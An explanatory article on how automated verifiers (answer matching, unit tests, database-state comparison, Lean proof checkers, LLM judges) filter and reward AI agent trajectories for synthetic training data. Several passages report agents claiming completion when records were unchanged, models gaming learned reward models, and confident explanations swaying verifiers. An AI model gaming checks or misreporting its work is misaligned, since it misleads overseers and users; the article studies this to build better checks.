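# Automated verifiers in AI agent loops and the quality of synthetic training data

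## What is an automated verifier, and where does it act?

An automated verifier is a procedure a machine can run that accepts, rejects or scores an output. It may be a program that runs tests, a proof checker that confirms each step of a mathematical argument, or another AI model with grading instructions. AI developers need verifiers because they now train language models partly on material that language models produced, and there is too much of it for staff to read. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robots, describes a verifier in general terms as a mapping from a context and a candidate to a score. The context holds the goal and whatever the verifier can observe. The candidate can be anything from one action to a whole run, and the score can be a yes or no, a number, or something richer.

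### Agents, synthetic data and ways to train on it

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software, called the harness, connects it to tools such as a file editor or a command line and lets it act in steps. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes a cycle in which the model reasons about the current state of its environment and issues an action, the action changes the environment, and the next step starts from the new state. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. The record of a rollout, including all the messages, tool calls, tool results and the final output, is called a trajectory.

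Synthetic data are training examples that an automated pipeline produces, usually with a language model as the generator. "Synthetic" means only that a procedure rather than a person made the example. It does not mean fake, as Li, Sun and Deng (2026) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*. The question may come from a real dataset, and the answer may be right. The model that generates the examples is the teacher and the model that trains on them is the student, though one model can be both.

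The simplest way to use such data is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given examples token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). SFT doesn't distinguish good examples from bad ones, so rejection sampling uses a verifier to filter them first. The generator makes several attempts at each task, and SFT uses only the attempts the verifier accepts.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts tasks while it trains instead of learning from a fixed file, and the verifier's grade for each attempt is the reward. Training makes attempts that score above a baseline more likely and attempts that score below it less likely. Li and colleagues explain that in rejection sampling the verifier changes which samples become training data, while in RLVR it changes the weight, positive or negative, of every sample. They also argue that the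 verifier makes it worthwhile to train a model on its own output, because without an outside signal the model can at best keep what it knows about the task and tends to degrade, an outcome known as model collapse.

### One coding task, four checks

Suppose a function in a software library counts the days between two dates but ignores leap years. For 28 February to 1 March 2024, it returns 1 instead of 2. The agent's task is to repair the function. The verifier is a test suite that calls the function with a dozen pairs of dates and accepts the repair if every result is right.

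During the run, the tests give the agent feedback. The agent edits the function, runs the suite, and reads that one test expected 2 and got 1. A rejection at this point leads to another edit, which uses only time and tokens. How useful the rejection is depends on its message. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that control computers and robots, argues that verification has to turn the gap between the expected and observed outcomes into guidance for the next action, which a bare yes or no does not provide. This kind of feedback also works where no test suite exists. In *DeepPresenter* (2026), the agent makes slide presentations, and a separate critic inspects the intermediate slides and writes down defects, such as low contrast, with a suggested fix. The pipeline adds the critic's text to the agent's context, and the agent revises the slides. The critic has its own context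 because an agent that judges its work within the same trajectory tends to justify what it has already done.

When the agent reports that it has finished, the harness can run the test suite once more on a clean copy of the library and release the patch only if the tests pass. If they fail, the harness starts a fresh attempt, hands the task to a person, or reports failure. This check does not change the model. A wrong patch still reaches the user if it passes the tests, and an attempt is wasted when a correct patch fails them.

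Now suppose the developer wants training data more than the patch. The pipeline runs the agent many times on this task and on thousands like it, and saves every trajectory. The test suite then filters the dataset, removing each trajectory it rejects, so the student learns neither to imitate that trajectory nor to avoid it. Acceptance matters more than rejection here, because SFT teaches everything the trajectory contains. If a wrong patch passes, the student learns to imitate both the patch and the steps that led to it. Pipelines often apply several filters in sequence. *DeepPresenter* first applies written rules about the task's constraints, then uses a language model to remove trajectories in which the agent failed to act on the critic's advice, and finally uses a model that can read images to remove slides with overlapping elements or broken pictures.

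In RLVR, the verifier's verdict is used as a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a common scheme. The model makes 16 attempts at the same question, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 repairs pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt then gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The negative weight makes the failing attempts less likely, whereas a filter would only discard them. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group.

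Some rejections inside reinforcement learning act as filters instead. The training program in *VeriGraph* (2026), a paper on data-analysis agents, masks a trajectory if the agent didn't submit an answer in time or made no successful tool call, so that trajectory contributes nothing to the update. Developers also reuse one verification system in several places. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), on an agent for graphical interfaces, describes a system that judges single actions before the agent executes them, sorts whole trajectories by quality for the training set, and supplies rewards.

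All four checks run while the pipeline is still producing its output, and each verdict changes what the pipeline does next without waiting for a person. Human reviewers inspect the work only after it is finished. Their verdicts are sparse because they are expensive, but Wan and colleagues rate them as the closest to the task's intent.

### How clean is the data that passes?

Verifiers sometimes accept a wrong output (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Judging a verifier requires both rates, because one that accepts everything has a TPR of 1 but also an FPR of 1.

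Neither rate answers the question a developer has about a filtered dataset, which is how much of it is correct. That also depends on the pool. Let c be the share of correct outputs before filtering, in a pool of N attempts. The pool holds c·N correct attempts, of which the verifier accepts TPR·c·N. It holds (1 − c)·N wrong ones, of which the verifier accepts FPR·(1 − c)·N. Divide the accepted correct attempts by everything accepted, and N cancels:

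share of accepted outputs that are correct = TPR·c / (TPR·c + FPR·(1 − c))

If 300 of 1,000 attempts are correct, a verifier with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2 accepts 270 of the correct attempts and 140 of the 700 wrong ones, so 66% of the resulting 410 examples are correct. On harder tasks, where only 50 of 1,000 attempts are correct, the same verifier accepts 45 correct attempts and 190 wrong ones, so only 19% of the resulting examples are correct.

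| Correct attempts among 1,000 | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Accepted data that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 720 | 40 | 95% |
| 300 | 270 | 140 | 66% |
| 50 | 45 | 190 | 19% |

The same verifier gives cleaner data on easy tasks than on hard ones because hard tasks produce more wrong attempts for it to let through. In the last row, filtering raises the share of correct examples from 5% to 19%, but four in five of the examples the student trains on would still be wrong.

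Statisticians call this quantity positive predictive value, and the same effect appears wherever the target is rare. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes a detector for AI-made images with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. If 1% of images are synthetic, only about 48% of the images it flags are synthetic.

*Odds Law* (2026) rewrites the formula in a form that is easier to use in one's head. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by TPR/FPR. For the verifier above the factor is 4.5, whatever the pool. Odds of 300 to 700 become 1.93 to 1, which is the 66% again. The same arithmetic gives the price of clean data on hard tasks: to get from 5% correct to 95% correct the odds must grow 361-fold, and a verifier with a TPR of 0.9 would need an FPR of about 0.25%. (When the verdicts serve as rewards the difference TPR − FPR, known as Youden's index, matters more than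 the ratio.)

How realistic are 0.9 and 0.2? Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, had 19 language models write verifiers for agent tasks and measured TPRs between 21% and 70%, with FPRs between about 4% and 21%. By that standard the example is generous to the verifier on correct outputs and harsh on wrong ones. The best-scoring model in their common harness, GPT-6-astra, wrote verifiers with an average TPR of 67.4% and an FPR of 5.4%. Put those rates into the 300-in-1,000 pool and the accepted data is 84% correct, although the filter throws away a third of the good attempts. A stricter verifier can thus give a smaller and cleaner dataset even though it is wrong about correct work much more often. (The wrong solutions in the benchmark are ones its makers constructed, so an agent's natural errors could give other rates.)

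*VisionFoundry* (2026), which generates images to train models that handle both pictures and text, reports better results. Its audit compared the verifier's decisions with manual labels for all 140 generated candidates. The verifier had a TPR of 90.8% and an FPR of 3.2%, which means 99 of the 100 candidates it kept were correct. But about 78% of the candidates were correct before filtering. If only 5% had been correct, the same two rates would have produced data that was only about 60% correct.

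The formula assumes that TPR and FPR stay constant as tasks get harder, but they may not. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) derive the same result for mathematical problems, with TPR fixed at 1 and a constant FPR, but concede that in practice the error rate varies with the difficulty of the problem and the range of possible answers. To test the prediction on real data, they sorted problems by how many attempts the model needed before the verifier had accepted at least one and rejected at least one, and had human experts re-grade a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts found 28% of them wrong where two attempts were enough, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. The share of wrong solutions rose as predicted. Scarcer correct attempts and a verifier that errs more often on hard problems would both put more wrong solutions in a developer's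 training data, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

Two language models re-graded solutions in the same experiment, and their figures were far lower, at 24.4% and 12.6% for the hardest group. An audit that relied on these models would have missed at least half of the errors the experts found.

Many pipelines make this problem worse by sampling a task until an answer passes. Suppose the model cannot solve a task and the verifier has an FPR of 0.2, so that each wrong answer has an independent 20% chance of being accepted. Then 16 attempts will yield at least one accepted answer 97% of the time, and the task will enter the dataset as if the model had solved it. Rao and colleagues' main argument against large sampling budgets is that the problems a bigger budget adds are mostly those where a pass is the weakest evidence of a correct answer.

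Studies that compare a verifier with human labels often also report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could take, which is 1 minus the chance agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. In the 1,000-attempt example, the verifier accepts 270 correct attempts and rejects 560 wrong ones, so it agrees with the truth 83% of the time. Chance alone would give 53.6%, so kappa is 0.63. For the pool with 5% correct, raw agreement falls only slightly, to 80.5%, but kappa drops to 0.25. A kappa from one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how the same verifier will do on a harder one.

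### History: from STaR to RLVR

The modern line of work starts with *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). They had a model write out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a dataset, kept only the reasoning that ended in the known correct answer, and fine-tuned the original model on it. The improved model then produced the next round's data. The model could learn nothing this way from questions it failed, so they also showed it the correct answers to those questions as hints, asked for reasoning that led to them, and stored the results without the hints. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a model with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5% with this method, compared with 60.0% after direct fine-tuning on the answers. A model thirty times larger scored 73.0%.

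From the start, checking only the answer clearly let through bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. With five options, a guess is right about 20% of the time. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly to collect more data, they got more right answers with bad reasoning, and the models trained on that data were worse. They also noted that their filter approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so failed attempts don't contribute to the update.

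*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on openly documented training methods, used verifiers in reinforcement learning and introduced the name RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). It used about 30,000 prompts. Half were instructions with constraints a program can check, and half were mathematics problems with known answers. Training gave a reward of 10 for a verified success and 0 otherwise. The gains were modest, with an 8-billion-parameter model rising from 84.3% to 87.6% on grade-school mathematics and a 70-billion-parameter model staying at 93.5%.

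Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* reported a much larger effect. Its first model was trained on rule-based rewards, mainly answer matching and test cases, without prior SFT, and its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these reasoning tasks because, in its experience, models trained at large scale learn to score well on them without doing the task. For the model it released as R1, DeepSeek then used a method close to STaR's. It sampled several responses per prompt from a partly trained model, kept the correct ones, and collected about 600,000 reasoning examples for SFT. Rules could not grade all of them, so for part of the data another language model compared each response with the reference answer.

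## What kinds of check can a machine run, and what does a pass prove?

Much of the reward that trained DeepSeek-R1 came from comparing the model's final answer with a stored correct one. This is the simplest check a machine can run. Other verifiers run a program, inspect the records an agent leaves, check the steps of a proof, or have another model read the whole trajectory. Passes and failures mean different things for each kind of check.

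### Matching a reference answer

The prompt tells the model to put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box at the end. A short program extracts the answer, removes differences of format such as spaces and trailing zeros, and compares the rest with the reference. A pass establishes that the two are equal under the program's rules. It says nothing about how the model got there, so the typical false positive is a right answer with bad reasoning, the problem Zelikman and colleagues had with STaR. (If the developer only wants the answer, this is no error at all. It becomes one when SFT teaches the student the reasoning as well.)

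A lucky pass is less likely when more answers are possible. In the AIME competition, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a random guess passes one time in a thousand, far less often than on STaR's multiple-choice questions.

The typical false negative is a correct answer in a form the program doesn't recognise, such as "0.5" where the reference has "1/2". Free text makes this much worse, because a sentence can be correctly paraphrased in many ways. Developers can add more formatting rules or have a language model compare the answers, as DeepSeek did for part of its data, but the model can make mistakes too. If the reference is wrong, a correct answer fails and an answer that repeats the mistake passes. Some pipelines check code patches in a similar way, by how much they overlap with a known fix, though two correct patches may share hardly any lines.

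### Running unit tests

Tests check what a program does, so two patches that share no text can both pass. The harness installs the software in an isolated environment, applies the agent's patch, and runs the program on chosen inputs. Repair tasks usually need two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the broken version and pass once the bug is fixed. Regression tests check that the patch has not broken anything that used to work.

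Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, showed how to collect such tests in bulk. They searched the histories of Python projects for changes that fixed something, ran the existing tests on the code before and after each change, and kept the tests that went from failing to passing. Where a change came with no tests, a model wrote some. This gave them 8,135 repair tasks, each with its own runnable environment.

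A pass proves that the program gave the expected results on the inputs in the suite. An agent might repair the function that counts the days between two dates by treating every fourth year as a leap year. If all dozen test pairs lie between 2000 and 2030, the patch passes, but it is wrong because 2100 is not a leap year. For 28 February to 1 March 2100, the function returns 2 instead of 1. False positives are typically like this one, with a bug on an input nobody thought to test.

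False negatives mostly come from tests that require a detail missing from the task description, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of an error message. A correct patch can also fail because a slow test machine exceeds the time limit. Yin and colleagues found that machine-written checks are especially prone to rejecting good work.

### Comparing records before and after a run

Many agents change bookings, close support tickets and issue refunds rather than write programs or answer questions. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a customer who wants a quiet hotel room, away from elevators and ice machines. The agent collects the booking reference, looks up the reservation and replies that it has added the request. The transcript looks fine, but the reservation's field for special requests is still empty.

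ThinkingBox, Microsoft's framework for testing such agents, compares the final records with the ones the task should have produced. This comparison is meaningful only if the harness controls everything that could affect the records. Every run starts from the same known data in a fresh environment, and the agent can change the data only through its tools for that task. A second model plays the customer and gives details such as the booking reference when the agent asks. At the end, the harness collects the records through a channel the agent never sees. It computes a hash of the database, a short fingerprint that changes if any record changes, and compares it with the hash of the expected result.

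Microsoft ran 12 models on 507 business tasks, 20 times each. Of the 121,680 trials, 79,853 failed the check. Without the database, 67.24% of these failures could have looked like successes, because the agent had called at least one tool that changes records, received no explicit error from its last tool call, and ended with a message that signalled completion. Nearly all the failures (98.95%) left the database in the wrong state, most often with a wrong value in some field.

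A pipeline that used those three signals as its verifier would have an FPR of 67%. Even if it accepted every successful run, 56% of the accepted trajectories would be failed runs, and a student trained on them would learn to report success after making a wrong booking.

A stricter check on tool calls does not solve this. A test could require the agent to fetch the booking, fetch the customer's profile, change the booking and update the ticket, in that order. It would then reject an agent that reads the ticket first or skips a profile it doesn't need, even though that agent can finish the task just as well. Microsoft therefore treats tool calls as supporting evidence, except where a task requires or forbids a particular action.

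A matching final state proves that the right changes reached the database in that one run. GPT-5.4, the best of the 12 models, passed 65% of its trials. It succeeded at least once on 91% of the tasks, but on all 20 attempts for only 25%. That reliability is enough for a developer who wants one good trajectory per task for a training set, but probably not for one who wants to deploy the agent.

The database also doesn't show what the agent told the customer, or whether it guessed a value and happened to be right, so false positives typically come from these two gaps. In the quiet-room task, the agent must also say that the hotel cannot guarantee the room, and there are many valid ways to phrase that. ThinkingBox uses an LLM judge for this one question and code for everything about the records. False negatives occur when several end states are acceptable but the task lists only one. An exact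 comparison fails an agent that enters "not near the lifts or ice machines" in the booking if the task lists different wording, although any hotel clerk would understand the note.

Agent World Model, a pipeline presented by Wang, Xu and colleagues in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the judge a much larger role. A language model builds 1,000 practice environments, such as imitation shops, travel sites and finance apps, each with a database, 10 tasks and an average of about 35 tools. For each task, the model also writes verification code that reads the database before and after the run, extracts the differences that matter for the task, and gives criteria for interpreting them. If the task is to cancel an order and refund the customer, the code might report the order's status at both times and whether a new refund appeared.

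An LLM judge then receives the code's findings and the agent's trajectory, and returns one of four final verdicts: completed, partially completed, agent error or environment error. The environment error verdict is needed because the environments are also machine-made and sometimes fail. A tool may time out or update only half of what it should, and a code check of the database alone would attribute the failure to the agent. To keep costs down, the pipeline allows errors in up to 10% of the items at each stage of construction.

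Wang and colleagues decided against relying on code alone. Code alone works only if a task's success can be specified perfectly and is visible in the state, which they call a fragile assumption. They point out that several well-known agent benchmarks needed revision after their checks misjudged runs. In their comparison, the judge with code evidence was more robust than code alone.

The drawback is that a pass no longer has the definite meaning it has in ThinkingBox. The judge may overrule correct code, especially when the trajectory is persuasive. The same model, GPT-5, also generated the tasks, the databases and the verification code, so a misreading of a task could affect all of them. Whether the benefit outweighs these risks depends on the environment. Where people have carefully prepared the records and the expected outcome, a judge has little to correct, and a narrow question like Microsoft's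 is safer. In a thousand generated environments that nobody has inspected, wrong verdicts from rigid code may well be the bigger problem.

### Checking a formal proof

A proof covers every case, whereas tests cover only the inputs in the suite and state comparison covers only one run. Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI agents, write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check each step. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if the step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and from what the kernel has already accepted. Because the kernel checks the finished proof, the other software that helps to produce it, including the language model, does not need to be reliable. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, saw this as a reason to let language models write proofs, since the checker rejects any nonsense they produce and the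 agent has to try again.

Repeated sampling is therefore much less dangerous here than elsewhere, because a sound kernel rejects every attempted proof of a false statement, however many an agent submits.

Kernels can have bugs too, and one was found in Lean's in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which claims that a simple procedure of halving and tripling always ends at 1, and Lean accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura, explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Anyone who sent such a definition straight to the kernel could prove a contradiction, and from that any statement. The false proof also passed nanoda, an independent checker meant to catch proofs that the kernel wrongly accepts. Nanoda had an unrelated bug, which its developers had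 fixed a week before the kernel bug came to light, but the copy that checked the proof was out of date. Lean's developers pushed a fix for the kernel an hour after they received the report.

De Moura reported several cases where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had let through, two days after Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of none. A researcher at OpenAI had used a security-focused AI to look for more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught every mistake the AI found.

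Since October, Lean has come with four extra checkers, which de Moura describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). One of them, con-leche, has a proof that everything it accepts holds in a model built from ordinary set theory. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker itself, but not faults in the compiler or supporting software, so there is also a version in a second programming language, and users can run both. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner adds that he has not yet seen an agent exploit a Lean bug unless someone explicitly asked it to. For practical purposes, it is still fair to say that Lean accepts no invalid proof, provided the user runs current versions of more than one checker.

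A more common problem is a valid proof of the wrong statement, and a better kernel doesn't prevent it. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the mathematics blog Xena, gives a two-line example. It defines the statement that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles the definition because the statement is well-formed.

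This mistake would soon show up, because nobody can prove a false statement. A worse mistake is to include assumptions in the formal version that no number can satisfy. The statement is then vacuously true, and Lean will accept a very short proof. A pipeline that generates its own statements and keeps whatever an agent can prove would readily collect such statements, because they are easy to prove.

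Some statements are much harder to check than others. A mathematician who knows Lean can check the statement of Fermat's theorem in a minute. The classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, is far harder. Its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages by around 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the proof in Lean within 24 days, in 43.1 million lines. The checker exposed problems that the journals had missed. Most were slips such as typographical errors and missing hypotheses, but Axiom considered 34 serious enough to call noteworthy. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that they found an issue in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem and had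 to use a different argument.

To trust the proof, somebody has to read the definitions that the final statement depends on, but not the 43.1 million lines. According to the Xena blog, these definitions take up around 5,600 lines of an AI-written library and include those of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. As of November, the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's agents had proved it.

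That is decent evidence, mainly against definitions that are too narrow. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the claim that the list is complete would be false and could not be proved. A definition that was too broad would be harder to notice this way, since a longer list is easier to prove complete.

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the one readers assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. Xena counts about 38 cases where the code does not state the paper's main result. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these cases stated the main result, but a dataset builder who labelled each paper "verified" because its code compiles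 would mislabel them.

The written argument can also differ from the formal one even when both prove the same theorem. A model that has to translate a written proof into Lean succeeds once Lean accepts its output, and it may change the argument to get there. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examine OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow and find that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Neither result affects the validity of the Lean proof, which the kernel checks. But the kernel doesn't check the written proof, so anyone who wants to train a model on the prose can't rely on the pass.

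A false negative here is a correct argument that the checker rejects, usually because it skips a step that any mathematician would fill in, so a rejection is weak evidence that a theorem is false. Large proofs can also be hard to check. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

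The same method works on software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years. The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. Fuzz tests can try only some inputs, but the proofs cover all inputs up to a limit, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives as 64 MB.

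The guarantee is strong but narrow. It concerns 239 entry points, so it excludes library code that none of them call. It holds in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and a user's laptop probably has a different processor. It also guarantees only that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The date function that ignores leap years would pass unless the test program contained an assertion about the number of days, because returning 1 instead of 2 doesn't cause a crash.

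### Asking another model

Politeness, clarity and sensible judgement are not recorded in a database and have no formal definition. To check them, a developer can give a language model the task, the output and perhaps a written rubric, and ask for a verdict. A pass shows that this model approved of the output under this prompt. That is evidence of quality, but developers have to compare the model's verdicts with human labels to learn how strong it is. False positives are typically fluent outputs that claim the agent did more than it did. A judge that read only the quiet-room agent's last message would have had no reason to fail it. False negatives are typically correct outputs that look unusual or rely on something the judge does not know. Judges do better with narrow questions and hard evidence. Where code can settle the point, such as whether the numbers in an agent's report appear in its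 tool results, there is little reason to ask a model.

A developer can fine-tune a verifier on trajectories with known verdicts instead of prompting a general model. The trained verifier can assess both the outcome, meaning whether the user got what they asked for, and the process, meaning whether each step made sense given the information the agent had. An agent can reach a correct outcome through a bad process, for example by guessing a customer's booking reference and happening to get it right. SFT on that trajectory would teach the student to guess.

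*Training Verifier to Assessing Complex Real-World Tool-Use Trajectories* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Tool-Verifier-7B, which is meant to control the quality of conversations in which an agent uses tools for a person. Earlier pipelines built their checks into the code that generates the data, which made the checks hard to reuse. Tool-Verifier is a separate model with 7 billion parameters that other pipelines can use. On 165 trajectories that people had validated, it did better than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model ten times its size. The test is small, so at an accuracy of 80%, for example, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. Sun and colleagues then used the verifier to build a set of 3,295 training examples, which outperformed an earlier dataset called APIGen-MT. Because they also changed how they generated the data, the comparison doesn't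 show how much of the gain came from the verifier.

### Tests and learned verifiers together

Running both a learned verifier and a test suite is useful only if they make different mistakes. Jain and colleagues tested whether they do on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems from GitHub. Their agent, a 32-billion-parameter model that is weak by today's standards, solved 34.4% of the problems in a single attempt. When it made 26 attempts per problem, at least one attempt was correct for 64.4% of the problems, which is the score a perfect verifier would have achieved by picking the best attempt each time.

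They built two verifiers to choose among the candidate patches. The first ran code to test each patch. Another agent, trained to write tests, looked at the project and wrote a script of ten varied tests for the bug. The verifier discarded any patch that failed more of the existing regression tests than the best candidates did, then gave each remaining patch one point per new test it passed. The second verifier was a 14-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on correct and incorrect trajectories, that judged patches without running any code. It read the task, the agent's steps and the final patch, then predicted "yes" or "no". The patch's score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

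Each verifier alone levelled off at 42–43%, no matter how many attempts it had to choose from. A verifier that combined the two reached 51%. Perfect selection would score roughly 30 points higher than a single attempt. Either verifier alone gained about 8 of those points, and the combined verifier gained about 17.

The reason seems to be that they fail on different patches. The tests measure behaviour directly, but they often can't separate a right patch from a wrong one, because both get the same score when no test covers the point where they differ. The learned verifier nearly always scores one patch above the other, since its score is a probability, but that score is influenced by style and by the reasoning the agent wrote down before the patch. A confident explanation can therefore raise the score of a wrong fix. The explanation has no effect on the tests, and the learned verifier can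 break ties between test scores. Even so, on about 13% of the problems the combination failed to pick a correct patch when there was one among the 26 candidates.

### The checks side by side

| Check | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a reference answer | The final answer equals the stored one under the program's rules | Whether the reasoning is sound; whether the stored answer is right |
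| Running unit tests | The program gave the expected results on the inputs in the suite | Its behaviour on all other inputs; whether the tests reflect the task |
| Comparing records before and after | This run left the records in the expected state | What the agent told the user; how it got there; effects outside the records; whether it would succeed again |
| Checking a formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms, if the checker is sound | Whether the statement says what its author meant; whether an accompanying written proof is correct |
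| Proving a software property | The property holds for every input within the stated limits, in the modelled environment | Any other property, including correct results; larger inputs; code outside the proof; real hardware |
| Asking an LLM judge or trained verifier | The model approved of what it read | Whether the output is correct; how far style and confident claims swayed the verdict |

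## How does a pipeline produce tasks, checks and training examples together?

For most of the checks described so far, somebody supplied the reference answer, the expected records or the statement to prove, and the verifier only had to compare the output against it. Developers who need thousands of tasks usually have a model write both the tasks and the checks, and either can be wrong.

Suppose a company's written procedure for monthly sales reports requires refunds to be counted against the month of the original sale. A model turns this procedure into a task by generating a file of transactions, asking for March's net sales, and writing an evaluator that checks for the correct figure. If the file leaves out the dates of the original sales, no agent can solve the task. If the request repeats the refund rule, an agent can pass without reading the procedure, even though the task is meant to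 give it practice using the procedure. If the evaluator subtracts each refund from the month in which the company paid it, it rejects correct reports and accepts those that make the same mistake.

An unsolvable task mostly wastes computing time, since no attempt passes and rejection sampling keeps nothing. A leak or a wrong evaluator does more damage, because some attempts pass and the student model trains on them. Pass rates alone often don't reveal these faults. *SETA* (2026), a paper on generating tasks for command-line agents, points out that when every attempt at a task fails, the task may be hard or its design may be flawed.

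Generated tasks are often impossible to complete. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) examined machine-made websites and found that only 48.6% of their tasks were feasible at first. Rule-based checks removed simple structural errors but missed broken workflows that made tasks impossible. Three rounds of verification and repair raised the feasible share to 90.7%.

### SKT: from a skill to a task

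*SKT* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short for skill-use training, presents a pipeline that checks each task before collecting training examples from it. An Agent Skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts and templates, that an agent can load when a job needs it. The sales-report procedure could be one. People have published more than 600,000 skills since October 2025, but many models are poor at recognising when a skill applies and at following it.

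The pipeline starts from a public library of skills. An LLM judge uses a rubric to keep the skills that could support a task with an objectively checkable result. The pipeline then draws one, two or three of them at a time. If it draws more than one, another judge decides whether they form a coherent workflow in which each skill has its own role. If they don't, the pipeline draws again.

A model then reads the chosen skills and writes a task package. The agent that later attempts the task gets the instruction, the input files and a description of the required output. It does not see the evaluator, the executable reference solution or the notes on what each skill is supposed to contribute. The package must pass three gates in a fixed order.

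The rule-based gate is ordinary code that checks that the package is complete, that the file paths work, and that the model opened every skill while writing the task. It then runs the reference solution in a clean workspace that holds only the task's inputs, and the evaluator has to give the result full credit. Without the clean workspace, a file left over from the writing session could make an unsolvable task look solvable. The gate also searches the visible files for reference values or skill rules copied word for word.

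A pass here proves that the evaluator accepts at least one solution. That solution may still be wrong, because the same model wrote both it and the evaluator. If the model misread the refund rule, the evaluator will accept the reference solution's wrong total. A reference solution that just prints a stored number would also pass.

At the agent-based gate, a language model looks for defects that code can't recognise. It checks that the instruction is clear about what to produce and where to save it, that the workspace contains all the information the task requires, and that no visible file paraphrases the answer or a decisive rule.

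The same gate also tests whether the task depends on the skills. An agent attempts the task once with the skills and once without them, with everything else unchanged, and it must score higher with them. An agent without the sales-report procedure would probably subtract refunds in the month of payment and get the wrong total. The comparison also catches an evaluator that gives every output full credit, because both runs would then get the same score.

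One pair of runs is weak evidence, though. If the skills make no difference and the agent gets full credit half the time and nothing otherwise, the run with the skills will still score higher a quarter of the time. The test also evaluates the skills together, so a set with one useful skill and two useless ones can pass.

The last gate checks that the task is hard enough. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model much smaller than the ones that later produce the training examples, attempts the task five times with the skills available. If three or more attempts get full credit, the task is too easy and goes back for repair. There is no lower limit, so a task that the model fails all five times passes.

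*CrossEnv* (2026) describes nearly the opposite rule for tasks that span several software environments. Its pipeline attempts each task five times and keeps it only if at least two attempts succeed. Two successes are good evidence that an agent can solve the task from the instruction alone. But the rule also discards many difficult tasks. If an agent solves a task 20% of the time, the pipeline has about a 74% chance of discarding it, whereas SKT would nearly always keep it. SKT's lack of a lower limit does little harm, because a task that no teacher can solve produces no training examples.

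When a package fails a gate, a repair model receives the reason, such as a broken file path, an ambiguous sentence in the instruction, or a shortcut that the difficulty runs exposed. The model revises the package, which then starts again at the rule-based gate, because a fix can break something that worked before. After a set number of repairs, the pipeline drops the package.

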